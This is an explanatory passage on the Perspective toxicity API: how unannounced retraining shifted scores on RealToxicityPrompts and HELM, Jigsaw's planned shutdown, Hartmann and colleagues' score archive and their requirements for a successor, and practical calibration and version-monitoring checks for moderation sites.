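The same text can also get a different score at a later date. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentence beginnings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. Its creators scored the prompts with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored them in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). They report that the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell by 49%, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

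The fall would probably have been smaller in a random sample. The creators chose equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of the old scores, although high scores are rare in ordinary text. The top ranges therefore included many sentences that the old version had scored too high. Another version would probably score some of these lower even if it were just as strict overall.

Retraining can also improve a model. Early versions of Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw reduced this bias by adding harmless Wikipedia articles containing words such as "gay" to the training data. But Jigsaw did not announce every update and gave users no way to keep using an old version. A site that kept its threshold at 0.5 could have started flagging far fewer messages after an update.

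Researchers who compared new scores with old ones could reach wrong conclusions. HELM, a public comparison of language models, kept the toxicity scores it obtained when it added each model. HELM had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored texts for all 37 models. In the ranking from least to most toxic, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place.

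### The end of the service

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced, demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and its own mission has moved on to other problems. After that date, nobody will be able to score new messages with Perspective or rerun old ones to check their scores.

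Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers compared it with other detectors in 83 of them, used it to evaluate language models in 61, to measure toxicity in online discussions in 50 and to filter language models' training text in 29, and critiqued it in 18. Using the same detector to filter a model's training text and evaluate the model can hide errors. If the detector wrongly flags African-American English, for example, filtering removes much of that dialect from the training text, and the detector's scores won't reveal the loss.

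Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a record of them. They published identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original datasets. Someone building a new detector can score the same texts and find which score on the new detector corresponds to 0.7 on Perspective. But the scores all date from May to August 2026, so researchers cannot use them to find out how an earlier version of Perspective would have scored the texts.

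Hartmann and colleagues also list ten requirements for a successor.

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every version a permanent label |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops applying |
| Context | Take account of the speaker, the target and the conversation |
| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree |
| Languages | Test and report each language separately |
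| Independence | Be open-source and belong to no single company |
| Transparency | Open its model, training data and labelling rules to inspection |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with the communities it affects |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits and publish the results |
| Sustainability | Have several funders, so that it survives if one leaves |

The problems with retraining make permanent versions necessary. Providing context is harder because collecting information about speakers and targets creates privacy risks, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge. They have not built or tested such a system, or estimated its cost.

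They argue that no available classifier both has fixed versions and clearly states what it measures. Detoxify, a popular open model, covers only seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service uses a model name ending in "latest", so the model can change while the name stays the same. Large language models have a similar problem, because each upgrade can change what a threshold means. On the support forum of Discourse, a program for running online forums, users recommended language models to people who asked what would replace Perspective. When one user complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough, another replied that it was several versions out of date.

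### Checks for a running detector

A site should set a threshold for each language using messages from its own users. Vidgen and colleagues suggest scoring the messages, drawing a sample spread evenly over the scores and having people label it. In their test, labels beyond the first 1,000 or so made the calibration curve only slightly more precise. The curve was least certain for scores between about 0.5 and 0.8, where many sites put their thresholds, so extra labels are most useful there.

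Such a sample contains a far larger share of high-scoring messages than the site's traffic does, so the site has to correct for this when it calculates precision. Suppose people label 50 messages scoring above 0.9 and find 40 toxic, then label 50 scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 and find 20 toxic. In the sample, 60% of messages above 0.8 are toxic. But if the site receives 100 messages a day in the upper range and 400 in the lower, about 80 + 160 = 240 of the 500 are toxic, so precision at a threshold of 0.8 is about 48%.

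The site should also use a fixed version of its detector and record the version and date with every score. Keeping the version fixed is easiest with a model the site can download. A fixed model will not learn new slang, so the site will eventually have to replace it. Before switching, the site can run both versions on the same labelled messages and choose a new threshold.

If the provider controls the model, a site can detect unannounced updates by scoring the same few hundred labelled messages every week and investigating any change in the results. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend using a similar control set for public benchmarks such as HELM, and rescoring all the older models whenever the control set's scores change.

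People also need to label new messages regularly, because a standing sample cannot show whether users have started writing differently. In another of Wu and Resnick's simulations, the share of positive items rose from 20% to 60% while the distribution of scores within each class stayed the same. With the old calibration curve, the estimated share was 24% for a weak classifier and 53% for a strong one. A surge of abuse on a site could cause a similar underestimate, because the same score would then mean a higher chance of toxicity.

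Users need a way to appeal removals, and a person should decide each appeal. Appeals can also reveal patterns, such as an unusually high number of wrongful removals in German. But they do not reveal toxic messages that the detector missed, and they are a poor measure of its error rate. If a site removes 1,000 messages, 50 writers appeal and 30 of them win, anywhere from 3% to 98% of the removals could have been wrong, because nobody has checked the other 950. Having a moderator review 100 randomly chosen removals would give a much better estimate.
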